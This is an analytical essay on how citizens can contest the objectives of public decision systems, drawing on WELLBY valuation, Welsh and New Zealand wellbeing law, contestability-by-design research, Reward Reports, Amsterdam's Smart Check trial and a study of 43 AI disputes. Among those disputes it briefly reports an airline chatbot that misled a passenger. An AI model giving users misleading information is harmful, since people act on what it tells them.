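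The lower figure comes from the Treasury's valuation of a QALY at about £70,000, which was based on what people would pay for better health. If a person in good health rates life at 8, and a life rated 1 is about as bad as being dead, then a year of good health is worth seven WELLBYs, and each is worth £10,000. The higher figure comes from research on how much extra income raises life satisfaction, including studies of lottery winners. The midpoint of the two figures is £13,000.

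Suppose a programme costs £3.5 million and raises the life satisfaction of 500 people by 0.3 points for two years, producing 300 WELLBYs. The programme passes at the central value, which makes these worth £3.9 million, but fails at the lower value, which makes them worth £3 million. A critic could challenge either of the estimates behind these values. If a life rated 2 is as bad as being dead, a QALY is worth six WELLBYs, not seven, and the lower value rises to about £11,700 per WELLBY. The estimate based on lottery winners may not apply to other people.

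A single price also implies that a point is worth the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top, which C disputes. Nobody has a right of appeal against the price, though economists can publish better estimates, departments can argue with the Treasury, and members of parliament can question ministers. A charity that loses its funding could challenge that decision in court, but it would face the same difficulty as C.

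The Green Book is a weaker excuse for the council than it seems, however, because it governs proposals by central government. A council spending its own money could show its results with C's weights beside the standard ones. The Treasury already provides a range of values, which analysts can use to test whether a programme passes under different assumptions.

### Asking the British public what matters

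In November 2010 Prime Minister David Cameron asked the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to measure national wellbeing. The ONS held a public debate on what mattered to people, which ran until April 2011. It organised 175 events, attended by about 7,250 people, and received 34,000 responses in all. Health, relationships, work and the environment were among the most common answers, and the ONS included them in the ten topics its wellbeing statistics covered.

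This was a rare chance for anyone to influence a wellbeing measure before officials had settled it. But the people who responded were volunteers, and the ONS added four questions to a large household survey in April 2011, before it had published the debate's findings. One of those questions asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, and the WELLBY is based on their answers. The public therefore had more influence over the list of topics than over the life satisfaction score that officials now convert into money.

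The ONS reviewed the measures again in 2022 and 2023 and expanded the set. It publishes them side by side instead of combining them into one index, so it doesn't have to decide how to weigh friendship against clean air. This makes the statistics easier to agree on, but useless by themselves for ranking two policies. Frey and Stutzer, who want happiness research to inform debate, not replace it, would probably consider this an advantage.

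### Goals in Welsh law

The National Assembly for Wales' *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* sets seven wellbeing goals, among them a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales, and a Wales of vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language. Each public body must set its own objectives to contribute to the goals and take all reasonable steps to meet them. Welsh ministers choose the national indicators that measure progress. They must consult public bodies, the Future Generations Commissioner and anyone else they consider appropriate, and they can revise the indicators at any time.

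Parents in the Afan Valley tried to use the Act in court in 2019, after Neath Port Talbot council decided to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School. They argued that losing the school would damage the community, and cohesive communities are one of the Act's seven goals. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Court refuses permission for challenge to decision by Welsh council to*, the council first responded that the Act created general duties and gave no individual a right to sue.

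Mrs Justice Lambert agreed and refused to let the case proceed. The BBC's *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'* reports that she called the Act's main duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and said the closure was consistent with the council's published objectives anyway. The parents' barrister, Rhodri Williams, called the Act toothless. Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, disagreed with some of the reasoning but did not intervene, partly because a decision at such an early stage would not set a precedent.

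Stokes and Smyth (2024), in *Hope-bearing Legislation*, count three High Court judges in two cases who thought judicial review could not enforce the Act, and argue that this view is too sweeping. The Act requires public bodies to take account of long-term needs, prevention and the involvement of other people, and courts routinely enforce such duties. A council that published no objectives at all would plainly be breaking the law. But a body that has considered something may usually decide how much weight to give it, including none. Even on Stokes and Smyth's reading, the parents could have made the council consider the community, but not keep the school.

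In March 2026 the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, published *Fit for the Future?*, a review of the Act's first ten years. The committee found good practice in places but no change across the system. Nearly 350 members of the public took part in its inquiry. Few had known much about the Act, and many described official consultations as tokenistic.

The commissioner's strongest power is to investigate a public body, which must respond to any recommendations but does not have to follow them. Commissioners had used it only twice. The committee asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges. The minister then responsible, Jane Hutt, said the lack of enforceable individual rights had been intentional. Several witnesses feared that stricter enforcement would make public bodies defensive. One reminded the committee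 that Israel had given a similar commissioner the power to delay legislation, and had abolished the post after a single term.

Many witnesses doubted that the national indicators were useful, and public bodies do not have to use them to track their own progress. Derek Walker, the current commissioner, nevertheless opposed an early review, because constantly changing the indicators would make it impossible to see whether anything had improved. The committee agreed. Keeping a measure open to dispute does have this drawback, but the government could reduce it by publishing the old indicator beside the new one for a few years.

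Elections provide another chance to challenge the measure. Under the Act, the government that took office after the May 2026 election had six months to set its own objectives, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales expects councils to review their local plans around their own elections in 2027 (*Cymru Can The Long View*, 2026).

### The end of New Zealand's wellbeing duty

New Zealand's parliament amended its public finance law in 2020 to require the finance minister to state each year the wellbeing objectives that would guide the Budget. The Treasury also had to report regularly on the country's wellbeing. The minister could choose any objectives, so the law did not commit the government to a particular idea of a good life, but it gave critics a yearly statement to compare with the spending.

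A later government repealed both duties. In the New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), officials argue that the wellbeing objectives duplicated other statements of the government's priorities and made those priorities harder to follow. They add that it was unclear whether the duties had achieved their purpose, and that future ministers could still publish wellbeing objectives. They acknowledge that most people who responded to a 2018 consultation had supported a legal duty. For the repeal, officials consulted only within government and parliament, and the Treasury's quality panel found that they had not met the standard for consultation.

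Once the bill was before parliament, the Finance and Expenditure Committee's *Have Your Say On Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025) invited public submissions until 7 July 2025. DPA, a disabled people's organisation, warned in *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025) that the repeal would reduce accountability and the collection of data that disabled people rely on. Sudden and Campbell's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025), written for a council of Christian social services, also asked the committee to keep the duties. New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* (2026) nevertheless removed both duties from 1 July 2026 and deleted the words "and wellbeing" from a heading in the older law.

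The repeal shows that a statute gives a wellbeing measure little protection, because a government with a majority can remove the measure more easily than a losing applicant can get a single weight changed. The officials' point about duplication is still reasonable, and six years is a short time to judge such a duty.

### Who can start a challenge, and how long it takes

| Channel | Who can start it? | What can it change? | How long does it take? |
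|---|---|---|---|
| Federal approval of Oregon's plan | HHS, whose consent the state needed | The method of ranking treatments | Seven months from refusal to approval |
| US disability rule | A patient, by complaining to HHS | One organisation's use of a discriminatory measure | No fixed time |
| NICE appeal | Organisations that took part in the appraisal | One recommendation | Usually months |
| English courts, as in Eisai | A company or group that the decision affects | The fairness of the procedure | About 18 months for Eisai |
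| Direction to NICE | The health secretary | The threshold for all standard appraisals | Under four months to create the power |
| Treasury's WELLBY value | The Treasury | The value that departments use | No timetable |
| ONS debate | Anyone, while it was open | The topics and statistics | Five months, with a full review over a decade later |
| Welsh indicators | Welsh ministers | The national indicators and milestones | No timetable |
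| New Zealand's finance law | The government, through parliament | Whether ministers must state wellbeing objectives | About 14 months from official advice to new law |

Outsiders can start an appeal, a complaint or a lawsuit, but these mostly change one recommendation or how officials reach it. Ministers can change the measure for everyone, and with NICE they did so in less time than Eisai took to obtain a spreadsheet. The ONS debate let anyone comment on the measure itself, but only when the government chose to hold the debate.

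Disabled Americans did better because they had a law against discrimination and a department willing to apply it to a formula. C has no such protection, but could ask the council for a version of Oregon's statistical test. The council could run it in an afternoon by applying C's weights to last year's applicants and counting how many places would have gone to someone else.

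## Can a system be designed so that its objective is open to dispute?

C would have to think of asking for that test and then persuade someone to run it. The council could instead have staff run it every year and send the results to councillors, whether or not anyone had complained. Contestability by design means building a system, and the organisation around it, so that people can dispute it at every stage from planning to use.

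### Human intervention from the start

Marco Almada proposed the approach in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019). Almada starts from Article 22 of the GDPR but thinks an appeal comes too late to be the only safeguard, because by then the designers have decided how to represent people as data. As Lyons and colleagues summarise the proposal, a representative sample of the people affected should take part in the design and look for risks. Once the system is running, people should get information about each decision and a way to contest it, perhaps through the same website.

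Almada also sets a minimum, which Lyons and colleagues quote as a requirement that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention "in a given automated decision". A council that did only this would help A, whose record is wrong, but not C.

Almada expects early participation to reduce later disputes. That is likely for disputes about oversights, such as a form with no space for a fluctuating income, but less likely for disputes about weights. B and C could attend the same design workshop, come to understand each other's views, and still want different formulas.

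Alfrink and colleagues combined this proposal with related research into a framework of five system features and six development practices. The right-hand column applies each to the invented council.

| Element | What the council could do |
|---|---|
| Feature: built-in safeguards | Have a second program score every file and send disagreements to a caseworker |
| Feature: interactive control | Let caseworkers correct an entry or override a ranking |
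| Feature: explanations | Tell applicants how the formula ranked them and why the council uses it |
| Feature: human review | Give applicants, or a charity acting for them, a reviewer who can change the decision |
| Feature: tools for scrutiny | Publish the formula with a calculator that lets outsiders try other weights |
| Practice: safeguards before development | Have councillors decide what the software may rank people by |
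| Practice: agonistic development | Let applicants and analysts argue for rival formulas before choosing one |
| Practice: quality checks during development | Test the formula on old files |
| Practice: quality checks after launch | Check each year who wins and who loses |
| Practice: risk mitigation | Train caseworkers to recognise the formula's limits |
| Practice: outside oversight | Let an ombudsman inspect the files and the formula |

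Several of these could work as intended in a council that never reconsiders its weights, because caseworkers can override rankings and reviewers can correct files for years under the same formula. The best chances to change the objective come before development, when councillors set limits and people can propose rival formulas. After launch, C depends mainly on the calculator, the yearly check and the ombudsman, and on someone with authority over the weights reviewing the results.

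The framework lists promising measures drawn from a small number of academic papers. Nobody had yet tried most of these measures in a working system.

### Five loops between citizens and a public system

In a democracy, citizens elect politicians, politicians make policy, developers translate the policy into software, and the software affects citizens. Alfrink and colleagues add five loops through which disputes can travel back up this chain.

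| Loop | Route | In the invented council | Can it reach the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From a person to whoever reviews a decision | A appeals against the recorded two years | No |
| 2 | From citizens to developers | Applicants help to design the form and test the model | Partly, where the developers choose the target or proxy |
| 3 | From citizens to policy-makers | C asks the councillors to change the weights | Yes |
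| 4 | From all appeals together to developers | Staff notice that many appeals concern the same faulty prediction | Partly, where a better proxy would serve the same policy |
| 5 | From all appeals together to policy-makers | Councillors learn that low scorers keep objecting to the weights | Yes |

Loops 4 and 5 can carry the same information to different people, and for C it is crucial who receives it. Developers who receive a hundred complaints about the weights can confirm that the software multiplies correctly and take no further action. Only the councillors can treat the complaints as a reason to reconsider the policy.

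Alfrink and colleagues observe that most research on contestability concerns either the first loop or participation at the very beginning of the second, when developers are still listing what a system should do. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025), for example, defines contestability as mechanisms that let people dispute, review and revise "automated outcomes". Political scientists have studied public participation in policy-making for decades, but Alfrink and colleagues suspect that this research offers little guidance on what should then happen to the software.

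### What stands in the way in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam study partly tested how officials would react to a more contestable system. The researchers made a two-minute video about an imaginary fleet of camera cars that find rubbish on the street and direct collection trucks to it. Some residents in the video feel spied on. The software also mistakes other objects for rubbish, and an outdated model sends trucks to the wrong places. Residents ask for explanations, contact the city, and discuss their concerns with an official. The city then labels the cars with their purpose, discards personal data, has a person check the images, and updates the model.

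Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the video to 17 civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed them about it. They identified 13 challenges. Five concern residents' ability to take part, three concern democratic control, and five concern the city's capacity, including money and staff.

Some complaints require a change of policy before any change of software. A developer could easily enter C's weights into the council's formula but would have no authority to do so. In Amsterdam, the politicians who commission a system and answer to voters often know too little about it to debate it properly, while the people who build and understand it don't answer to voters. Residents mostly take part in individual projects, after officials have settled the policy. One official thought direct participation added the most value at that stage. That may be true of designing a form,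 but C could take part only after the councillors had chosen the weights.

Contracts can add years to the delay. Amsterdam's contracts with outside suppliers typically last three years, so when the city learns something new about responsible technology, it often has to wait for the next tender to make it a requirement. Purchasing managers sometimes think they are buying a service, such as parking enforcement, and forget to set conditions for the software inside it. A council that buys a ranking system should therefore reserve the right to change the weights during the contract, or the supplier may be able to refuse changes that councillors have voted for.

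The civil servants also reported that after an election, nobody routinely updates a system's business rules, the detailed instructions that translate a policy into something a programmer can code. So when a new city government changes the policy, the old rules may keep running. Suppose voters elect councillors who promised to put the worst-off first. Unless someone remembers to change the formula, every point of satisfaction will keep its weight of 1, and C will lose under a policy the voters rejected. The council could prevent this by making the weights expire six months after each election unless the new councillors vote to renew them. This would give the councillors a regular occasion to discuss them, and applicants would know in advance when the rule might change.

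As a more modest improvement, Amsterdam is working to make every requirement in a system traceable to the person who set it, so that C would at least know whom to write to.

Finally, better-off residents complain more. Wealthy neighbourhoods in Amsterdam report more stray rubbish than poor ones, so the city serves them better than officials consider fair. Suppose residents of a wealthy district report 40 of its 100 heaps of rubbish, while residents of a poor district report 20 of its 200. If the city assigns trucks in proportion to reports, two-thirds of them go to the wealthy district, which has one-third of the rubbish.

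The city could correct for this by dividing each district's reports by its reporting rate, which gives 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 heaps and 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200. It would first have to learn the rates, for example by inspecting a random sample of streets. The real trial behind the video had a similar purpose, because a camera car finds rubbish whether or not anyone reports it. Grievances about an objective are harder to count because inspecting streets doesn't reveal them. The council would have to ask a random sample of applicants what they thought of the formula, including people who had never complained.

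Some of the civil servants thought it was still reasonable to change a system after an individual complaint if most citizens would benefit. That test makes sense for rubbish collection, but it is a poor way to judge C's argument that a small group with very low scores should come before a larger group that is better off.

The researchers interviewed 17 officials but no residents. Ten of the officials worked in innovation and research, and all 17 were giving first impressions of a short film. Their accounts are good evidence that these obstacles exist, because they were describing weaknesses in their own organisation, but the interviews cannot show how often an obstacle has stopped a justified complaint.

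### Individual and collective channels

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation for *Two Means to an End Goal*. The paper distinguishes challenges by one person from challenges by a group, and challenges in court from challenges elsewhere. Earlier sections include cases of all four combinations.

| | Outside court | In court |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A's appeal to the council | The customer's case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria |
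| Collective | The seven patient organisations' statement on donated livers | The French organisations' case against the family-benefits score |

Individual challenges rarely change a system, in or out of court. An organisation can usually satisfy one person by changing one result, and that person then has little reason to continue. A group can compare many cases, share the cost of an expert and keep going after one member has won. Schmude and colleagues also recommend opening design decisions to public deliberation, so that people can object before the system makes a harmful decision.

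Of the four combinations, a collective challenge outside court can address an objective most directly, because the group doesn't have to frame its complaint as a breach of the law. The patient organisations could ask for quality of life to count in the liver scheme. But whoever runs a system can ignore such a challenge, whereas a court can compel a public body to respond. A credible threat to sue may therefore help a group get more from a consultation.

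A city may also have no procedure for hearing a group. The Amsterdam officials said their participation projects treat everyone as an individual and have no way for one resident to speak for others. If C attended such a meeting, C's view would count as one opinion, even if 300 other applicants shared it.

### Reward Reports

People can organise against an objective only if they know what it is. Reward Reports are documents in which the people who run a system record what it optimises and why, and update the record whenever they change the system.

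The idea comes from research on reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total of a numerical score called the reward. The software maximizes

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + … + *γ*ᴴ*r*ᴴ

- *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards in successive periods.
- *H* is the time horizon, the last period that counts.
- *γ* is the discount factor, a number above 0 and no higher than 1. The smaller it is, the less later rewards count.

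Each of these is part of the objective and can decide who wins. On the council's original records, A would gain 2 points a year for two years, and B 1 point a year for six. If *γ* is 1, B wins by 6 to 4. If *γ* is 0.7, A wins, because A's total is 2 + 1.4 = 3.4, while B's is 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24 + 0.17, or about 2.9. A factor of 0.7 is a steep discount, but an engineer could set it without telling anyone outside the project.

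Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, argue that specifying a reward often amounts to a public policy decision. They point out that a social media company can measure how long people stay on its site, but people presumably visit to share and find things they care about. An audit of individual recommendations could overlook this mismatch because it lies in the task the company set. Gilbert and colleagues want Reward Reports to let outsiders examine what a system optimizes and challenge it in court, even when the system does not use reinforcement learning.

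A second paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), sets out six sections. The council might fill them in like this.

| Section | What it records | The council's entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | The support team, since April 2026 |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the measures in the objective, other measures that staff monitor, and known failures | Goal: the most WELLBYs per place, with a weight of 1 for everyone. Also monitored: places for people who start below 3. Known risk: false answers |
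| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, who else has an interest, and how people can contest it | Replaces ranking by caseworkers. Reviewers hear appeals about facts, and councillors hear petitions about weights |
| Implementation | How designers built the objective, how they measure it, and the limits of the data | Predicted change × years, with no discount. Scores come from one interview |
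| Evaluation | Tests of the system, including comparisons with other designs | C's weights would have changed 11 of last year's 40 places |
| System maintenance | The next review, events that trigger an earlier one, and a log of changes | Review every three years, or sooner if 50 applicants request it or fewer than four places go to people who start below 3. No changes so far |

The entry on optimization intent would give C a stated objective to dispute, and the evaluation would show how strong C's objection was, which C could not work out from a single file. The triggers matter even more, because if the council listed only its own three-year review, it would still control when anyone could reopen the question. The second paper's examples of triggers are a group of stakeholders with the power to demand an audit and a measure that crosses a safety threshold.

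The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with feedback from users. Gilbert and colleagues worked with the chatbot's designers on a Reward Report. It raises questions that the model's technical documentation did not cover, such as which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public use. The example shows that a company can document a complicated system in this way, but not that a Reward Report has ever led anyone to change an objective.

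The designers also write the report. They may not recognise a weight of 1 as a choice, or they may describe a disputed aim so broadly that nobody could object, as governments do in court. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* describes how documents about AI systems are often hard for the public to understand and give readers no way to change anything. It borrows a distinction between nominal transparency, where information is available, and effective transparency, where people can use it. The council's table would provide only nominal transparency if it sat on a website that applicants never visited, or if the councillors had no duty to answer the petitions it mentions.

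### A public register of appeals and rule changes

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. It also proposes that reviewers respond to every substantial point and that petitions for a rule change get an answer. Amsterdam already has a register that explains in general terms how its algorithms work, and a register of appeals would add people's objections to those algorithms.

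A year in the council's register might look like this.

| Ground of appeal | Appeals | Upheld | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of years | 60 | 21 | Staff now confirm the number with each applicant |
| Wrong starting score | 40 | 9 | None |
| A point should count for more at the bottom of the scale | 100 | 0 | Sent to councillors, who kept the weights by seven votes to four and published their reasons |

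A reviewer has to reject all 100 complaints in the last row, but through the register they still reach people who can change the weights. C loses in the end, but seven councillors have had to defend the result under their own names, and the four who disagreed can raise the matter again.

Staff would have to sort appeals by what people object to, which takes judgment. An applicant who writes "your score is an insult" may mean that the score is wrong or that the council should not score people. If the form offers only factual errors as grounds, applicants who object to the rule will have to tick one of those, and the register will contain no objections to the objective. The form should include a box for disagreement with the rule itself. The council would also have to remove personal details before publishing appeals, since a description of someone's hardship could identify them in a small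 town.

A register can also exist mainly for show. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns that organisations can win trust by displaying procedures that change little, and that appeals which change little teach people not to take the process seriously. The column on rule changes makes this easier to detect. If it reads "none" for ten years, either the rule is very good or the council isn't listening to objections, and a journalist can ask the council which explanation is right.

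### Smart Check and Amsterdam's benefit recipients

Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about Smart Check before using it. The model was supposed to identify which applications for social assistance the city should investigate for errors or fraud. In 2025 MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project. The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to choose them more fairly than its caseworkers did.

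The city consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members opposed the model because they feared it would discriminate and objected to treating people who ask for help as suspects. The city could test whether the model discriminated, but the second objection was to the model's purpose, and making the model more accurate could not have answered it.

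The camera-car interviews probably include a developer's view of the same dispute. Alfrink and colleagues report that an advisory council had recently advised against using AI to evaluate applications for assistance, though they don't name the system. Someone who had worked on the proposal felt that the council had not fully understood the design, despite considerable effort to explain it. That may have been true, but a person can fully understand a risk score and still think the city should not calculate one. An official who treats every objection as a misunderstanding will respond with another explanation.

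The city continued with Smart Check and tested it for bias. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data to reduce the difference. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. It wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned Smart Check in November 2023, and caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate.

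The Participation Council got the outcome it wanted, but apparently not for the main reason it had given. The city ran the trial despite the council's opposition, and the model then failed the city's own standards of fairness and accuracy. If the model had met those standards, the city might well have kept it. The recipients' criticism may have encouraged the city to test so carefully, but its influence cannot be separated from that of earlier Dutch welfare scandals, which had made officials cautious about discrimination.

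The city also deserves some credit for consulting the people affected before launch, running a limited trial and stopping when the results were bad, which is more than Arkansas or Idaho did. But it had already chosen the model's purpose when it asked for their opinion. If the recipients had helped to set the objective, they could have proposed a different use for the same data, such as finding applicants who were entitled to more help than they had requested. An advisory body can suggest this at any time, but adopting the suggestion costs much less before the city has paid for a fraud model.

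### Managed feedback and agonistic design

Contestability by design could be criticised for turning opposition into free advice. Alfrink and colleagues describe its aim as "leveraging conflict for continuous system improvement". People who want a system improved can welcome this, but those who want it gone become unpaid testers. The rubbish video illustrates the danger, because residents who feel watched get a label on the car and a promise to discard personal data, while the car keeps driving past their homes. Nobody in the video asks the city to collect rubbish without cameras, and the process it shows has no stage at which the city could agree to do so.

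Participation can have the same effect. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) cites research on public involvement in science which found that including people often becomes an end in itself, on terms set by those in power. The organisers choose the question, the participants answer it, and the organisers can then say that they consulted everyone, even if they ignore every answer.

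Supporters of agonistic design reply that the mistake is treating conflict as something to resolve. They follow Chantal Mouffe, who wants opponents to keep arguing as legitimate adversaries. On this view, a formula is only a temporary settlement between people who still disagree, and designers should make it easy to revise or reverse. People should also be able to demand that a system represent them differently, or refuse to let it represent them at all, as Smart Check's opponents wanted to do.

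Alfrink and colleagues express the idea as a metaphor, the Agonistic Arena, in which a public AI system is a place where people confront each other over how it should work. They drew an infographic based on the metaphor and gave it to 18 practitioners in five workshops, who used it to redesign existing public systems and produced ten concepts. The researchers found that other metaphors, including the familiar Black Box, competed with theirs. A designer who pictures a black box will try to open it, which adds little here because the council's formula is already open. Picturing an arena leads the designer to ask who gets to argue with whom, which is much closer to what C needs. However, the workshops produced only early concepts, and a city can sketch an arena without committing to build one.

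Alfrink goes further in *Propositions to accompany the PhD thesis Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, holding that governments cannot be trusted with AI, that distrust of AI is productive, and that the most responsible way to govern AI is through democracy itself. This fits the main recommendation of the camera-car study, which is to connect AI systems to elected politicians as well as to the residents who attend workshops. It also implies a limit on what designers can achieve, because they can build a calculator for trying other weights, but this would not give C a vote in the council chamber.

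The agonistic reply is convincing about what goes wrong in consultations that aim for agreement, but less helpful about how an argument should end. The council has one place to fill this month, and B, C and the councillors may never agree. Some procedure has to produce a decision in the meantime, and whoever controls that procedure has the power that agonistic design was supposed to keep open to challenge. The best available answer may be a vote whose result expires on a set date, after which the losing side can try again under the same rules.

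One way to tell whether a process lets people dispute a system's objective, rather than only comment on it, is to ask whether it could end with the system switched off, and who could switch it off. Amsterdam could switch off Smart Check, but the Participation Council could only advise it to. The hypothetical council could give applicants more power by agreeing in advance to suspend the formula if, for instance, two-thirds of a random sample of them rejected it after hearing both sides. If the formula were suspended, the council would need another way to fill its places, such as a lottery or a caseworker's judgment, and that method would also have critics.

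Designing for reversal also works better for some decisions than for others. The council can restore its old weights next year and offer C the next free place. A hospital can change its formula just as easily, but it cannot take back a transplanted liver, so people need most of their opportunities to dispute a transplant rule before it takes effect.

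## Which challenges succeed, and how do institutions respond?

Few organisations have a procedure that could lead them to switch off their own system, so people who object to a system's purpose usually have to apply pressure from outside. Pi and colleagues followed 43 disputes in which people did this. Some people challenged a single result and others a whole system, so the data allow a rough comparison of what each kind of challenge achieved.

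### Choosing and coding the disputes

Pi and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI, for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "petition", and got 296 results. They added press coverage and the cases from two earlier studies, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), which examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which examined 48 incidents that drew some public response. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They kept a case only if identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, which ruled out manifestos and general online discussion. They stopped at 43 cases, when further ones added nothing new to their categories.

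One researcher coded every case, and two others each recoded half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed a source, and settled these by discussion.

The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' and professional bodies, and regulators. Regulators count as challengers when they cannot enforce their own decisions. The challengers contested a system's outputs, its design, the context in which it was used, the practices of the organisation using it (such as secrecy), or the system's infrastructure, such as a data centre. A dispute could lead to relief for individuals, a change to the system or its removal, a wider change of policy or practice, or little or nothing.

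### What challengers attacked and what they got

Pi and colleagues did not publish totals for each combination, so the table below is my own count from the codes in their appendix. Each case appears under the leftmost result that applies to it.

| What the challengers attacked | Cases | System abandoned | Rules or practices changed | Only repair or compensation | No change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
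| Outputs only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Design, but not the context of use | 21 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Context of use, with or without design | 13 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Other combinations | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Challengers contested a system's design or its context of use in 34 of the 43 cases, and 24 of those cases brought some change. Only three cases concerned outputs alone. In one, a passenger misled by Air Canada's chatbot received compensation, and the airline updated the chatbot. In another, civil society groups reached a mediated deal with Google over antisemitic search suggestions. The third, the Italian prime minister's claim over deepfake videos of her, was still open.

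Ordinary appeals rarely make the news, so these figures do not show that broad challenges do better than narrow ones. A study of press coverage would miss both the British panel that approved 128 liver patients for the waiting list and most failed objections to a system's purpose. If 1,000 groups objected to a purpose, 30 got press coverage and 20 of those won, such a study would find a success rate of two-thirds. If the other 970 all failed, the true rate would be 2%. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they could see only public disputes, and call their study exploratory.

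Their categories also only partly match the distinction between challenging decisions and challenging objectives. They count writers' lawsuit over pirated books in the AI company Anthropic's training data as a challenge to design, although the complaint was about where the data came from.

A dispute in New Zealand fits much better. The public health service used a tool that ranked patients waiting for surgery partly by ethnicity, to offset existing inequities. In 2023 critics, including the political party ACT and some clinicians, attacked it as racial discrimination. A review found the tool ethically justifiable, but in August 2024 the service said it would stop using it because clinical need should come first. The critics had challenged a weight in the tool's objective, and they succeeded in about a year. That weight was meant to help disadvantaged patients, so letting people contest an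 objective does not necessarily favour people in C's position.

### Six ways to resist a challenge

Organisations usually resisted, and Pi and colleagues sort their responses into six groups. Most organisations used more than one response. The counts in the last column are again this report's own.

| Response | Example | What the council could tell C | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity | "Our supplier chose the weights" | 15 |
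| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at NEDA, an American eating disorder charity, accused a user of lying about its chatbot | "Very few applicants start below 3" | 15 |
| Restrict who can complain, or where | The face recognition company Clearview AI said an Illinois privacy law did not cover a New York company | "You can appeal only against errors of fact" | 9 |
| Justify the system | São Paulo's metro defended face recognition on grounds of public safety | "Counting everyone's points equally is fair" | 20 |
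| Avoid scrutiny | Confidentiality agreements stopped officials in Peculiar, Missouri, from telling residents about a planned data centre | "The formula is confidential" | 16 |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring workers and kept monitoring them | "We will consider it at the next review" | At least 5 |

An institution answers a challenge to an algorithm's objective only by justifying that objective. The other responses concern who is to blame, what happened, who may complain, or when something will change. A council that defends equal weights at least gives C a position to argue against.

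The list favors the challengers because it classes every response as a way to limit accountability. Some of these responses may be true. When Detroit police arrested a pregnant woman after a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the officers may well have been at fault along with the software. Pi and colleagues accept that blaming the people who use a system is sometimes valid.

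### Stanford's vaccines and Salta's pregnancy predictions

Two disputes have the same codes for what the challengers attacked and how the institution responded, but they ended very differently.

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine allocated its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Michigan Public (2020) reported that the hospital selected only seven of its more than 1,300 residents for these doses. Residents are qualified doctors still in training, and they often treat COVID-19 patients. The hospital had ranked staff by a "Vaccination Sequence Score", which combined a handful of weighted factors (BigDATAwire, 2020). The score used rules that people had written, not machine learning (PBS). An article in GovTech criticized the ranking for putting a 68-year-old radiologist and executives working from home ahead of 29-year-old residents who were in the emergency department every day.

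Correct records can produce such a ranking. Suppose a score gave half a point for each year of age and ten points for daily contact with infected patients. A 68-year-old radiologist with no such contact would get 34 points, and a 29-year-old resident with daily contact would get 24.5. The resident would come first only if contact were worth more than 19.5 points.

About 100 residents and fellows protested, and Stanford apologised the same day. In a statement quoted by Palo Alto Online (2020), it blamed errors in "the execution of our vaccine distribution plan" and said its intention had been ethical and equitable. Within days the hospital replaced the formula and had people guide the allocation. The residents had challenged the weights, but they seem to have shared the hospital's aim of protecting the staff most at risk, so the hospital could drop the formula without abandoning that aim.

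The other dispute concerns a system that the Argentine province of Salta developed with Microsoft to predict teenage pregnancy. After the system launched in 2018, an artificial intelligence laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires published a detailed technical critique. Campaigners condemned the profiling of poor and Indigenous girls, and critics said the system oversimplified a complex social problem. More accurate predictions would not have answered either objection. Pi and colleagues list the dispute as unresolved after more than eight years.

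### Five factors behind the outcomes

The first of the five factors Pi and colleagues identify is harm that people can trace to someone. Stanford's residents knew who had missed out and who had written the rules, while a girl in Salta might never learn that a computer had flagged her. Tracing harm is also difficult when several organisations are involved. Job applicants have accused the software company Workday of discrimination, but the rejections came from many employers, and Workday said it only supplied the tool. That case was still open after three years.

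Coalitions help too. By this report's count, individuals acted without any organisation or regulator in only two of the 43 cases: the Air Canada passenger, and a McDonald's customer who sued over the recording of voices at a drive-through and got nothing. But having many supporters is not enough. Thousands of people signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, and no company paused.

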